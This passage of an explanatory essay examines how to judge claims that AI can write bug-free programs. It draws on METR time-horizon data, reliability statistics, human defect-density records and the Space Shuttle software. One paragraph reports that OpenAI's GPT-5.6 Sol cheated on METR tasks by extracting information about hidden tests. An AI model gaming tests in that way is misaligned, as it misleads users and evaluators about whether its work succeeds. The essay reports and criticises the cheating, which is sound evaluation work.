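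Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a relation between the 50% and 80% horizons. His *constant-hazard model* assumes that an AI system has the same chance of ruining the job in each minute of work the task would take a human. Its success rate then halves each time the task grows by the length of the 50% horizon. For example, a system with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Under this model, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*T*₅₀), where *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon.

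| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min |

The prediction is close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Ord was examining, but more than three times too long for Opus 4.5. All three predictions are too long. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had convinced him that AI systems are more likely to fail early in a task than later, so their success rate falls faster on short tasks and more slowly on long ones. In that analysis, the chance of success is exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*κ*), where *λ* sets the time scale and *κ* the shape. A *κ* of 1 gives a constant hazard rate, and AI systems cluster around 0.6. A *κ* of 0.6 predicts an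 80% horizon of 44 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is closer but still too long. Ord was puzzled by the discrepancy and suggested that the data for any one model might be noisy.

The choice of curve matters far more at higher success rates. For Opus 4.5, the constant-hazard model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a *κ* of 0.6 gives about 15 seconds. Ord notes that METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than the declining-hazard one and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain. METR doesn't publish them because measuring them would require many more tasks, nearly all very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

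Extrapolating to long tasks is no safer. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a program would take a professional 400 hours. The constant-hazard model gives a success rate of about one in 34 million, while a *κ* of 0.6 gives one in 120. A judge therefore can't use METR's horizons to determine how often AI will succeed at a large program, even if the program resembles METR's tasks. Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise smoothly with the time a task takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

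A horizon also depends on what counts as a success. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In some runs, the model extracted information about the hidden tests. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, it estimated a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure is the only defensible choice when judging whether code is bug-free, since a user gains nothing from a program that passed its tests by finding the answers.

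METR's measurements have become less precise as models have improved. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. To address this, METR published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

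Success rates on everyday work are lower than METR's charts suggest. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates from company data that the 80% horizon on real work is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The chart he criticises puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours. Part of the gap arises because METR times professionals who are new to each task, and someone who knows the project would be faster. Naam's OpenAI figure also includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. But METR's tasks are deliberately self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while a shop manager's four pages are neither complete nor easy to score.

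### How many trials it takes

Once a judge has chosen a success rate, the number of trials follows from a short calculation. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *p*^*n*. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is better than *p*, the judge needs a run of successes so long that a system with rate *p* would achieve it at most 5% of the time. Setting *p*^*n* = 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

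*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(*p*),

rounded up to a whole number. Allowing one failure requires about half as many trials again.

| Success rate to be shown | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Solving the same equation for *p* gives the success rate that a given record supports. The 20 out of 20 that Marcus and Brundage require for proofs supports only "at least 86%". Three out of three, the best possible result for a task that a benchmark runs three times, supports only "at least 37%", and a single perfect program supports "at least 5%". The tool-hire manager's 19 out of 20 supports "at least 78%".

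These figures describe how surprising the record would be if the true rate were lower. They don't mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate exceeds 86%, since that chance also depends on what the judge believed beforehand. After 20 successes in 20 trials, someone who started out treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would put the chance of a 21st success at 21/22, or about 95%. That is a best guess about the next program, whereas 86% is a lower bound that the evidence supports.

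The judge must fix the number of trials in advance and count all of them. A system with a true success rate of 80% has a 4.4% chance of succeeding 14 times in a row. If ten companies each submit such a system, there is a 36% chance that at least one passes. A company that keeps running trials until it gets 14 successes in a row will also get them eventually, and it can then report those 14 accurately while leaving out the earlier failures.

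Judging the trials takes a lot of expert time, even if running them doesn't. If each program gets the 80 hours of expert review suggested earlier for the tool-hire program, 59 programs take 4,720 hours, which is more than two years of one person's work, and 299 programs take about 12 years. A panel that examines fewer programs to save time should accept that it can only support a weaker claim.

Reviewers also miss faults. Suppose they notice a fault in only 80% of the programs that contain one. If 59 out of 59 programs pass review, we can be 95% confident that at most 5% of programs would fail it, but up to 6.25% (5% ÷ 0.8) could be faulty. The count of passes overstates the success rate more when faults are harder to notice.

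### When trials are not independent or representative

The arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and that they are a fair sample of the programs the claim is about. Running one description 59 times violates the second assumption. If every run succeeds, the judge learns only that the system is good at that description, and GPT-5's results show that success on one task may say little about success on another of similar length.

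Running several tasks several times each is better, but the total number of runs then makes the result look more precise than it is. *One Success Isn't Reliability* includes 10,140 runs of GPT-5.2. If they had been independent, the 95% confidence interval around the model's 46.3% success rate would have extended about one percentage point either way. The reported interval extends more than three, because it was calculated by resampling whole tasks, with the 20 runs of each kept together. By that measure, the 10,140 runs contain about as much information as 960 independent ones. Raghavendra and colleagues instead treat their 852 runs on 284 tasks as independent. Their interval of 3.3 points either way for GPT-5.4 is therefore probably too narrow as a guide to how the model would do on other tasks of the same type.

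Repetition is least informative when the AI makes the same mistake each time. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes coding agents whose failures are consistent and silent. It also points out that taking the most common answer from several runs, a popular way to improve accuracy, assumes the runs are independent. An agent's early choices affect everything that follows, which undermines that assumption. If an AI system treats every day as 24 hours long, it may put the clock fault in all 20 versions of the tool-hire program, and the most common answer would then be wrong.

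A sample can also be unrepresentative because of how it was chosen. A company picking its own demonstrations will favour web shops over compilers, and program descriptions taken from public sources may have been in the AI's training data. Even an honest panel may choose programs that are easy to judge, which tend to be the ones with precise specifications. The simplest protection is to define the population first, such as programs that small businesses ordered from contractors last year, and draw from it at random. The result then applies only to that population and the version of the AI tested, so a new version needs a new sample.

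### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Applying the same formula to how often a finished program fails requires a great deal of failure-free use. IEC 61508 sets failure limits on one scale for functions that operate occasionally and on another for those that run continuously. The table gives the limit at each level and the amount of use without a dangerous failure needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a system meets it.

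| Level | Limit per demand | Demands without failure | Limit per hour | Years without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 in 1 million | 342 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 in 10 million | 3,420 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1 in 100 million | 34,200 |

A laboratory can simulate 30,000 boiler emergencies, but it cannot run a test for 34,200 years. The standard therefore prescribes methods of design, review and testing for software, with stricter methods at higher levels.

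Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA set out the problem in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A common target for the most critical functions on an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing with 95% confidence that software meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running at once, the test would take about 342 years. If the software fails and programmers fix the fault, the program has changed, so strictly speaking the test has to start again.

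Butler and Finelli also argued that engineers can't avoid the long test by having separate teams write several versions. Suppose two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, a rate that is practical to measure. If their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But independence is an assumption, and confirming that the two versions fail together no more often than that would require testing the pair for about 100 million hours.

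Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion that year from a different starting point. By their rule, a program that has not failed so far has an even chance of running as long again, so expecting a billion hours without failure requires a billion hours of evidence. A person can claim more only with strong confidence from another source. They considered the possible sources, including the falling failure rate as faults are repaired, the record of similar products, separately written versions and formal proof, and judged that none could justify confidence at that level.

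Their argument limits what anyone could demonstrate about code in an aircraft or a reactor, and the limit is the same whether AI or humans wrote it. It doesn't prevent AI from writing a good booking program, which needs far less than a billion hours between failures.

### The probability that a program has no faults

Testing can support a claim about how rarely a program fails, but it can't show that a program is literally "bug-free", meaning that it can never fail. With a success rate *p* of 100%, ln(*p*) in the sample-size formula is zero, so the required number of trials is infinite. A judge can still have some degree of belief that a program has no faults, but that probability is separate from the failure rate. A program with a one-in-ten chance of being faultless might, if it does have faults, fail every day or once in 5,000 years.

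*Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in which One Channel is "Possibly Perfect"* (Bev Littlewood and John Rushby, 2012) applies this quantity to a safety system with two channels, either of which can shut down a plant. One channel is elaborate, so engineers assume it has faults and measure how often it fails. The other is simple enough that it may have none. Suppose the elaborate channel fails on one demand in 1,000, and there is a one-in-100 chance that the simple channel contains any fault. Both can fail together only if the elaborate channel fails and the simple one is faulty, so the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in 100,000.

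Engineers can multiply the other channel's failure rate by the simple channel's probability of imperfection, because whether the simple channel contains a fault doesn't depend on the input. Multiplying two failure rates would be wrong here, since a hard input may make both channels fail. The hard part is then justifying the two numbers. Engineers have to support the one in 100 with evidence such as the simplicity of the design or a proof, and if they have misunderstood the plant, that mistake may make them wrongly confident in both channels.

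Failure-free use can raise the probability that a program is faultless, but by how much depends on how often its faults would appear if it had any. Suppose a judge gives the tool-hire program a 10% chance of having no faults, and twenty shops then use it for six months without a failure, for a total of ten years of use. If a faulty version would contain one fault that appears every 1.58 years on average, it would have only a 0.18% chance of running that long without a failure, so the judge should now be 98% sure that the program is faultless. If the fault would appear every 5,000 years on average, that chance would be 99.8%, and the judge's estimate should stay at about 10%. A third of the faults in IBM's data were in the 5,000-year class.

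## How close expert human teams come to bug-free software

The last example assumed a 10% starting chance. A judge can base a better starting estimate on the record of human programmers. That record also shows whether experts ever deliver 10,000 lines with no faults, which matters to anyone who reads Marcus's prediction as a comparison with human work.

### Published defect densities

The most widely repeated figures come from Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete*. The first edition (1993) put the industry average at about 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of delivered code, and many web pages copy the passage, including *Bugs per lines of code* (2007). The 2004 edition lowered the range to between 1 and 25, as quoted in yegor256's lecture slides, *Defects Density*. People still repeat both ranges as if they were measurements. McConnell described them as "industry average experience"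 and didn't state how many projects they were based on, how long people had used the programs or what counted as an error. He added that projects with ten times as many errors tend to go unreported, probably because nobody finishes them.

He gave narrower figures for two kinds of team. Microsoft found 10 to 20 defects per 1,000 lines during in-house testing and 0.5 per 1,000 in released products, according to a source he lists as "Moore 1992". If those figures are right, Microsoft's testers caught at least 95% of the defects that anyone reported.

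The other figure is for *Cleanroom* development, which Harlan Mills pioneered at IBM. Cleanroom programmers don't run their own code. They reason through each piece in a group review until everyone agrees it meets its specification. A separate team then tests the program on random inputs that resemble real use. McConnell credits the method with 3 defects per 1,000 lines in testing and 0.1 after release. His source is Cobb and Mills, who were promoting the method.

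Other practitioners give similar figures for the best work. Gerard Holzmann, a software researcher at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, cites a rule of thumb of one defect per 1,000 lines after all reviews and tests. Exceptional effort can sometimes reduce that to one per 10,000, he writes, but nobody knows how to reach zero reliably in large applications. Rod Chapman, an engineer on one project, reported an even lower rate of 0.04 defects per 1,000 lines after delivery, or four per 100,000. Rogers (2002) passed on his message in *Ada success story in IEEE Software*. Engineers have reason to publicise a result like that, so such reports are weak evidence of how often good teams achieve it.

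### Automated scans of open and commercial code

The company Coverity produced larger samples by running one tool over hundreds of millions of lines of code. The tool is a *static analyser*, which reads code without running it and looks for patterns that usually indicate a defect, such as using memory after the program has released it. Coverity's *Scan Report on Open Source Software* calculates defect density using only the defects the tool finds, and doesn't count comments or blank lines as code.

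Silicon UK's *Open Source Code Is As Good As Proprietary, Says Coverity* reports the 2011 results, and SecurityWeek reported those for 2012. The 2013 figures come from Synopsys' *Coverity Scan Report Finds Open Source Software Quality Outpaces Proprietary Code* (2014) and TechCentral.ie's *Open source trounces proprietary software for code defects*.

| Year | Open source, defects per 1,000 lines | Proprietary, defects per 1,000 lines |
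|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 2012 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 2013 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

Coverity found 0.61 defects per 1,000 lines of open-source code in 2014, according to Synopsys' *2014 Coverity Scan Report* (2015). Coverity calls anything up to 1.0 good quality by industry standards.

The 50% rise in measured defect density between 2011 and 2012 probably doesn't mean that open-source programmers became that much more careless. The sample grew from 37 million lines to 68 million, so it contained different programs. Coverity had also rebuilt its tool for the 2011 scan to find more defects, and a better tool raises the measured defect density even of unchanged code.

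These densities also leave out every fault that the tool can't detect. A static analyser can't check code against the tool-hire shop's intention to charge one day for one night, so it would miss the clock fault. It can also miss serious, more technical faults. In 2014, after the discovery of Heartbleed, a security flaw in software that protects much of the web's traffic, Coverity argued that the flaw was hard to detect by static analysis.

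### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle's flight software is the best evidence that people can write a large program with almost no faults. Fishman called it "bug-free" and "as perfect as human beings have achieved" in *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996). The program had 420,000 lines, and its latest three versions at the time had one error each. The latest 11 had 17 errors in total. Fishman estimated that a commercial program of similar complexity would have 5,000.

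A group of 260 people in Houston, part of IBM until 1994, maintained the software for $35 million a year, or about $83 a line every year for a program that first flew in 1981. The bet between Marcus and Brundage allows a one-time cost of about $100 a line. The group's budget was only part of the cost. NASA spent another six to nine months testing each release after delivery, according to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996). Another 1.4 million lines of supporting software were used to build, simulate and test the flight code. They had to be just as good, since a faulty simulator could hide a fault in the flight code.

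The specification ran to 40,000 pages, roughly one for every ten lines of code. Adding GPS navigation to the Shuttle took 6,366 lines of code and 2,500 pages of specification. At the program's overall ratio, the tool-hire manager would have to supply more than 1,100 pages for her 12,000 lines, instead of four. NASA's engineers were expert customers, very unlike Marcus's "non-expert user".

Programmers and testers reported to different managers and competed to find errors. The programmers inspected their code line by line, hoping to leave the testers nothing to find. By Fishman's account, the group found 85% of errors before formal testing began and 99.9% before delivery. It kept a record of every error for almost 20 years, including how earlier checks had missed it. After fixing a fault, staff changed the part of the process that had let it through and searched the rest of the program for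 similar faults. During astronaut training, for example, the Shuttle's robot arm stopped moving because of a rounding error. The group found eight other places in the code with a similar calculation. Seven were harmless, but the eighth was used to point the main antenna and could have cut off contact with the ground.

A release of the space shuttle's flight software took up to 28 months, so several were in progress at once, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993).

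NASA's records don't support calling the software bug-free, though. The National Research Council's 1993 assessment counted 16 reports since 1981 of the most severe errors, which could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. Eight of these errors had been in software that flew. Twelve other, less severe errors had appeared during flights. For one mission in 1992, NASA had about 50 waivers in force for the main flight software, each a decision to fly with a known problem.

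*Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) gives a fuller account by an engineer who had worked on checking the software. The developers dealt with 2,764 errors before the first flight, and Orr estimates that about 55 of them could have been fatal. When Challenger was lost in January 1986, for reasons unrelated to software, the program still contained more than 300 errors that people found over the next 25 years. One of them had flown on 24 missions. In a rare kind of emergency abort, it could have cut off fuel to the steering jets, and switching to the backup software would not have helped. Another fault affected the timing of the commands that release the boosters and the fuel tank. Orr estimates that a flight NASA tried to launch in June 1984 had a one in six chance of triggering it. The launch stopped six seconds before lift-off for another reason, and engineers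 fixed the fault before the next attempt.

After flights resumed in September 1988, however, nobody found another potentially fatal error in software that had already flown. The Shuttle never had to switch to its backup software in flight either, but NASA called off the first launch attempt, on 10 April 1981, because the fifth computer couldn't start its backup program alongside the other four. Garman (1981), in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*, traced the problem to a small, improbable fault.

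The figures of one error per version and 300 undiscovered errors can both be correct, because each version changed only part of the program. A version that changed as many lines as the GPS upgrade and contained one new error would have 0.16 errors per 1,000 lines of new code, but 0.002 per 1,000 lines when averaged over all 420,000 lines. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004) examined 22 versions of the software and concluded that some traditional measures of finding and repairing defects don't suit a program released in successive versions.

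The 300 errors of 1986 amount to about 0.7 per 1,000 lines, if the program was about as long then as it was ten years later. That is no better than McConnell's figure for Microsoft, though people searched the Shuttle's code far harder and for far longer. The Shuttle group then cut its error rate by 90% in a decade, according to Fishman. The record shows that people can come very close to perfection, but it covers one program that they had flown and repaired for 15 years, a history that a new booking program doesn't have.

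### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports how well different people wrote the same program. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, without consulting each other. The program reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version was only several hundred lines long and had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

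Six versions never failed. Seventeen of the other 21 gave the right answer on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. An AI system would match these students, who were capable but not experienced professionals, if six of its 27 attempts at this specification never failed.

The experiment mainly tested whether separately written versions fail independently, which people must assume when they run several versions at once and take a majority vote. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently, and eight versions failed together on two of those inputs. Some of the programmers had separately made the same mistake. For instance, several assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true once the computer has rounded the numbers.

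Supporters of voting systems attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misdescribed it. Their original conclusion was limited to the one problem they had set. Voting among versions has become attractive again because AI makes extra versions cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes, so whether versions share mistakes matters more than it did when each one took someone weeks to write.

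### One expert over four decades

Donald Knuth, a Stanford computer scientist, is among the most expert programmers. In March 1978 he began logging every change he made to TeX, the typesetting program he wrote and that mathematicians still use. *The Errors of TeX* (Knuth, 1989) contains the full log of more than 850 entries over ten years, sorted into 15 categories. In *Notes on the Errors of TeX*, he explained that he hoped an honest list of one person's mistakes would teach others something.

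The 850 entries in Knuth's log of TeX include improvements as well as bugs. Among the entries from the first days of debugging, number 20 makes a diagnostic listing easier to read, while number 21 gives a value to a variable that in one case had none. Under the conventions Herzig and colleagues used for bug reports, the first is an improvement and the second is a bug. Dividing 850 by the program's length would therefore not give a defect density comparable with Microsoft's.

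Knuth stopped adding features to TeX long ago, and he now looks at reported problems only once every several years, after volunteers have checked them. In 2014 he had about two dozen potential problems to consider. For the next round, somewhat to his surprise, he received more than 250 (Knuth, 2021, *The TeX tuneup of 2021*). Some of them were bugs. One fault, from a list that Oleinik compiled, involves errors that happen while TeX is recording how it breaks a paragraph into lines. The user can't see the error message, and TeX appears to have frozen.

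Few users will ever have encountered that fault, but the program was still not bug-free after a famous expert had worked on it for 43 years while thousands of knowledgeable readers checked his work.

### The chance of no faults in 10,000 lines

A defect density can be turned into the chance that a program has no faults at all. Suppose that every line has the same small chance of containing a fault, whatever the other lines contain. At *d* faults per 1,000 lines, a given line is clean with probability 1 − *d*/1000. A program of *L* thousand lines is fault-free only if every line is clean, so the chance is

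(1 − *d*/1000)^(1000*L*) ≈ e^(−*dL*).

For 10,000 lines, *L* is 10. The table applies the formula to the figures above.

| Record | Faults per 1,000 lines | Average faults in 10,000 lines | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| McConnell (2004), low end of the industry range | 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
| Shuttle in 1986, counting errors found later | 0.71 | 7.1 | 0.08% |
| Coverity, open source, 2013 | 0.59 | 5.9 | 0.3% |
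| Microsoft, released products | 0.5 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Cleanroom, and Holzmann's "exceptional effort" | 0.1 | 1 | 37% |
| Chapman's project | 0.04 | 0.4 | 67% |
| Shuttle in 1996, one error per version | 0.0024 | 0.024 | 98% |

By these figures, a good commercial team almost never delivers 10,000 lines without a fault, and a Cleanroom team does so about one time in three. The same formula implies that for half of all 10,000-line programs to be fault-free, programmers can leave only one fault per 14,000 lines. For 80% to be fault-free, they can leave one per 45,000, and for 95%, one per 195,000. Only the last row of the table meets the 95% mark, because it divides new errors by a total that is mostly old code. At the density of 0.16 from the GPS example, the Shuttle group's chance of writing 10,000 new lines without a fault falls to about 21%.

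Knight and Leveson's experiment offers a small check on the formula. They found 45 faults in the 27 versions, an average of 1.67 each. The formula predicts that e^(−1.67), or 19%, of the versions would have no faults. That is about five versions, and six never failed.

Real faults aren't spread so evenly, since some programmers are better than others and some parts of a program are harder. When fault density varies between programs, applying the formula to the average gives the lowest possible share of fault-free programs. If half of a company's programs have no faults and the other half have one per 1,000 lines, the average is 0.5 per 1,000 lines, but half of the programs are fault-free, rather than the 0.7% the formula gives. An average density therefore doesn't rule out that a particular team, or a particular AI system, has written a fault-free program.

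It also takes a lot of fault-free code to establish a low fault density. The typewriter software that Cobb and Mills described had no reported failure in 63,000 lines. Even if it had no faults at all, that would show with 95% confidence only that the density was below 0.048 faults per thousand lines. At that density, a 10,000-line program has a 62% chance of being fault-free. Showing a 95% chance with the same confidence would take about 584,000 lines without a fault, which is equivalent to the 59 fault-free programs in a row calculated earlier for a 95% success rate.

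All of these figures are too low because defect density counts only faults that somebody has found. Shape of Code, a blog on software engineering data, analysed fixes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers. On average, developers made 42% of the fixes within 200 days of a version's release and the rest later. If a Cleanroom team stopped counting after 200 days and had found the same share of its faults by then, including the later faults would raise its density from 0.1 to 0.24 faults per thousand lines and lower its chance of a fault-free 10,000-line program from 37% to 9%. The adjusted figures still exclude faults that nobody has found yet.

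### Old faults found in 2026

Some faults stay hidden for decades in code that experts have reviewed many times. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 7 April 2026) reports that many of the security holes Anthropic's newest model found in widely used software were ten or twenty years old.

The oldest flaw was in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. For 27 years, it would have let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total, and also produced several dozen other findings, according to Anthropic figures quoted by PC Gamer. Another flaw had been in FFmpeg, the video software inside most browsers and phones, for 16 years. Anthropic says automated testing tools had run the faulty line five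 million times without exposing the flaw.

The software's maintainers treated the reports as real, even though Anthropic was advertising its own model. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that FFmpeg's developers publicly thanked the company for sending working patches. OpenBSD's flaw has also been fixed.

These cases don't yield a defect density, since Anthropic was looking for security holes and the programs are far longer than 10,000 lines. But they affect how human and AI code should be compared, because most of the human figures above date from before 2015, when nobody could search code this way. A fair comparison would run the same search on both. If a judge uses a 2026 model to find faults in an AI's program and compares the count with Microsoft's 0.5, the AI's code will have been searched much more thoroughly than the human code was.

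Anthropic also showcased a 17-year-old flaw that its model found in FreeBSD, another operating system. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* traces the faulty code to a University of Michigan program that MIT had also adopted. MIT fixed its copy in 2007, and flyingpenguin argues that this fix was in the model's training data and the model merely retrieved it. If so, the discovery was less impressive, but the human record looks worse, because FreeBSD's developers copied the unfixed version in 2008, when the fix was already available, and didn't correct it until March 2026.

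## Comparing AI-written code with human-written code

The figures for human-written code so far come from other programs, mostly from other decades, and from people who looked for faults in different ways. A direct comparison gives people and AI the same work and checks both results in the same way. Which side does better can still depend on which people are recruited, what help each side gets and how the faults are counted.

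### Choosing the people

Suppose the tool-hire manager also sends her description to a small firm with a separate tester, and six months of testing and use reveal three faults in the firm's program. The AI's program, with six faults, has fewer than the lone contractor's nine but more than the firm's three. The Manifold creator had in mind a median programmer at a big technology company, while Marcus and Brundage referred to human experts, so the same AI program could meet one standard but not the other.

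The human sample has to include people who never deliver a program. Suppose a manager hires 20 contractors, three never deliver anything, and 15 of the other 17 deliver a good program. The human success rate is 88% if it counts only those who delivered, but 75% if it counts everyone hired. An AI that succeeds 80% of the time would look worse than the contractors by the first measure and better by the second.

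Finding people who will work without AI has also become harder. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a follow-up to its trial of how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. Some developers declined to take part, and others kept some of their work out of the study. METR thinks the true speedup was therefore probably larger than its data suggest, and it now considers this kind of trial unreliable. Anyone who recruits programmers for an AI-free baseline faces a similar problem, because those who agree may differ from those who refuse. Letting participants use AI as they normally would means comparing AI alone with a person using AI.

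### Giving both sides the same job

A fair comparison gives the human programmers and the AI system the same description of the software and the same access to the person who wrote it. For example, if a manager writes "one day" in a four-page description but means one night, a contractor who can phone her will learn this, while an AI system that has only the description has to guess.

The AI and the human programmer also need the same chance to revise. Someone usually reviews professional code, and the programmer corrects it, before it reaches users. If a judge compares that code with an AI's first attempt, part of any difference comes from the review.

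A judge can't hold both time and money equal. In the earlier example, the contractor charged $10,000 and the AI cost $250. With equal budgets, the AI could make 40 attempts, or make one and spend $9,750 on testing. With equal time, such as one afternoon, the AI might deliver a whole program while the contractor finishes a few screens. If both work as they normally would, the contractor has weeks to think and may well leave fewer faults. Marcus's sentence doesn't limit time or money, so normal working conditions seem the fairest choice, as long as the judge reports the cost along with the number of faults.

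A comparison of AI-written and human-written code should use tests that neither side supplied. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined repairs that coding agents had made to slow programs. Many came with tests, but for most of the accepted repairs, those tests also passed on the unrepaired code, so they couldn't show that the repair had worked.

The comparison also depends on whether faults are counted per line or per program. If the contractor had needed 24,000 lines for the job that the AI did in 12,000, his nine faults would make a density of 0.375 per 1,000 lines, lower than the AI's 0.5, even though the AI's program had only six faults. When both sides have done the same job, faults per program is the fairer measure, because the manager wants one working program.

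Finally, reviewers shouldn't know whether a person or an AI wrote the code, because their opinion of AI may affect their judgement. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers rated how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its automatic tests. For changes that only reorganise code, 146 respondents rated the AI-written version lower than the human-written one, and 21 rated it higher. For added tests, the figures were 81 and 39. The survey probably overstates the effect of knowing that AI wrote the code, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about explanation from a human.

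### METR's study of March 2026

METR (2026) provides the best template so far for such a comparison. It started from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. An AI system gets the project's code and a problem report, writes a change, and passes if the change satisfies automatic tests. METR wanted to know how often the projects' *maintainers*, who decide what goes into the code, would accept the changes that passed.

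METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes that covered 95 of the 500 problems. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: three versions of Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. METR asked the maintainers to accept each change or request corrections, as they would at work. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. It told them that people had written some of the changes but didn't identify the source of any.

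The most useful part of METR's design is the 47 human-written changes it mixed in, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. Maintainers disagree with one another and standards shift, so even good code has a fair chance of rejection. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, the model scored 50%.

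After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the human-written changes for comparison, METR would have reported a gap of 35 points, about a third of which would have come from the maintainers' inconsistency.

The 68% corresponds to 32 of 47 human-written changes, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 54% to 80%. A raw acceptance rate of 34% could therefore mean an adjusted score anywhere between 43% and 63%. METR did not include this uncertainty in its error bars. Repeating the study with several times as many human-written changes would narrow this range.

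The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection. Some changes didn't fix the reported problem or contained a bug. Others fixed it but broke something else. The rest worked but were badly written, for example verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons concern bugs in the sense of Marcus's prediction, so the 24-point gap overstates how often the tests missed a bug. Much of the progress between models was also in code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly by writing tidier code, while GPT-5 was substantially weaker in this respect than the Anthropic models.

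The choice of grader had an even larger effect on time horizons. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the automatic tests, and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers' decisions. The benchmark's tasks span a narrow range of lengths, so neither number is precise, but METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the horizon.

The most important limit METR names is that the agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to the maintainers' objections, whereas human programmers normally revise their work after feedback. The human-written changes in the study were final versions that had already been through review. For this reason METR doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable code, and it expects that better instructions could fix many of the rejected changes. Other conditions favoured the AI, since the maintainers ignored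 missing tests that they would normally have required, and METR removed leftover debugging files. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human-written changes, which were already part of their projects.

The changes were also small. The human versions averaged about 17 lines, and the existing project supplied all the surrounding design. The study is a good model for comparing AI-written and human-written code, but it provides little evidence about whether AI or humans write better programs of 10,000 lines.

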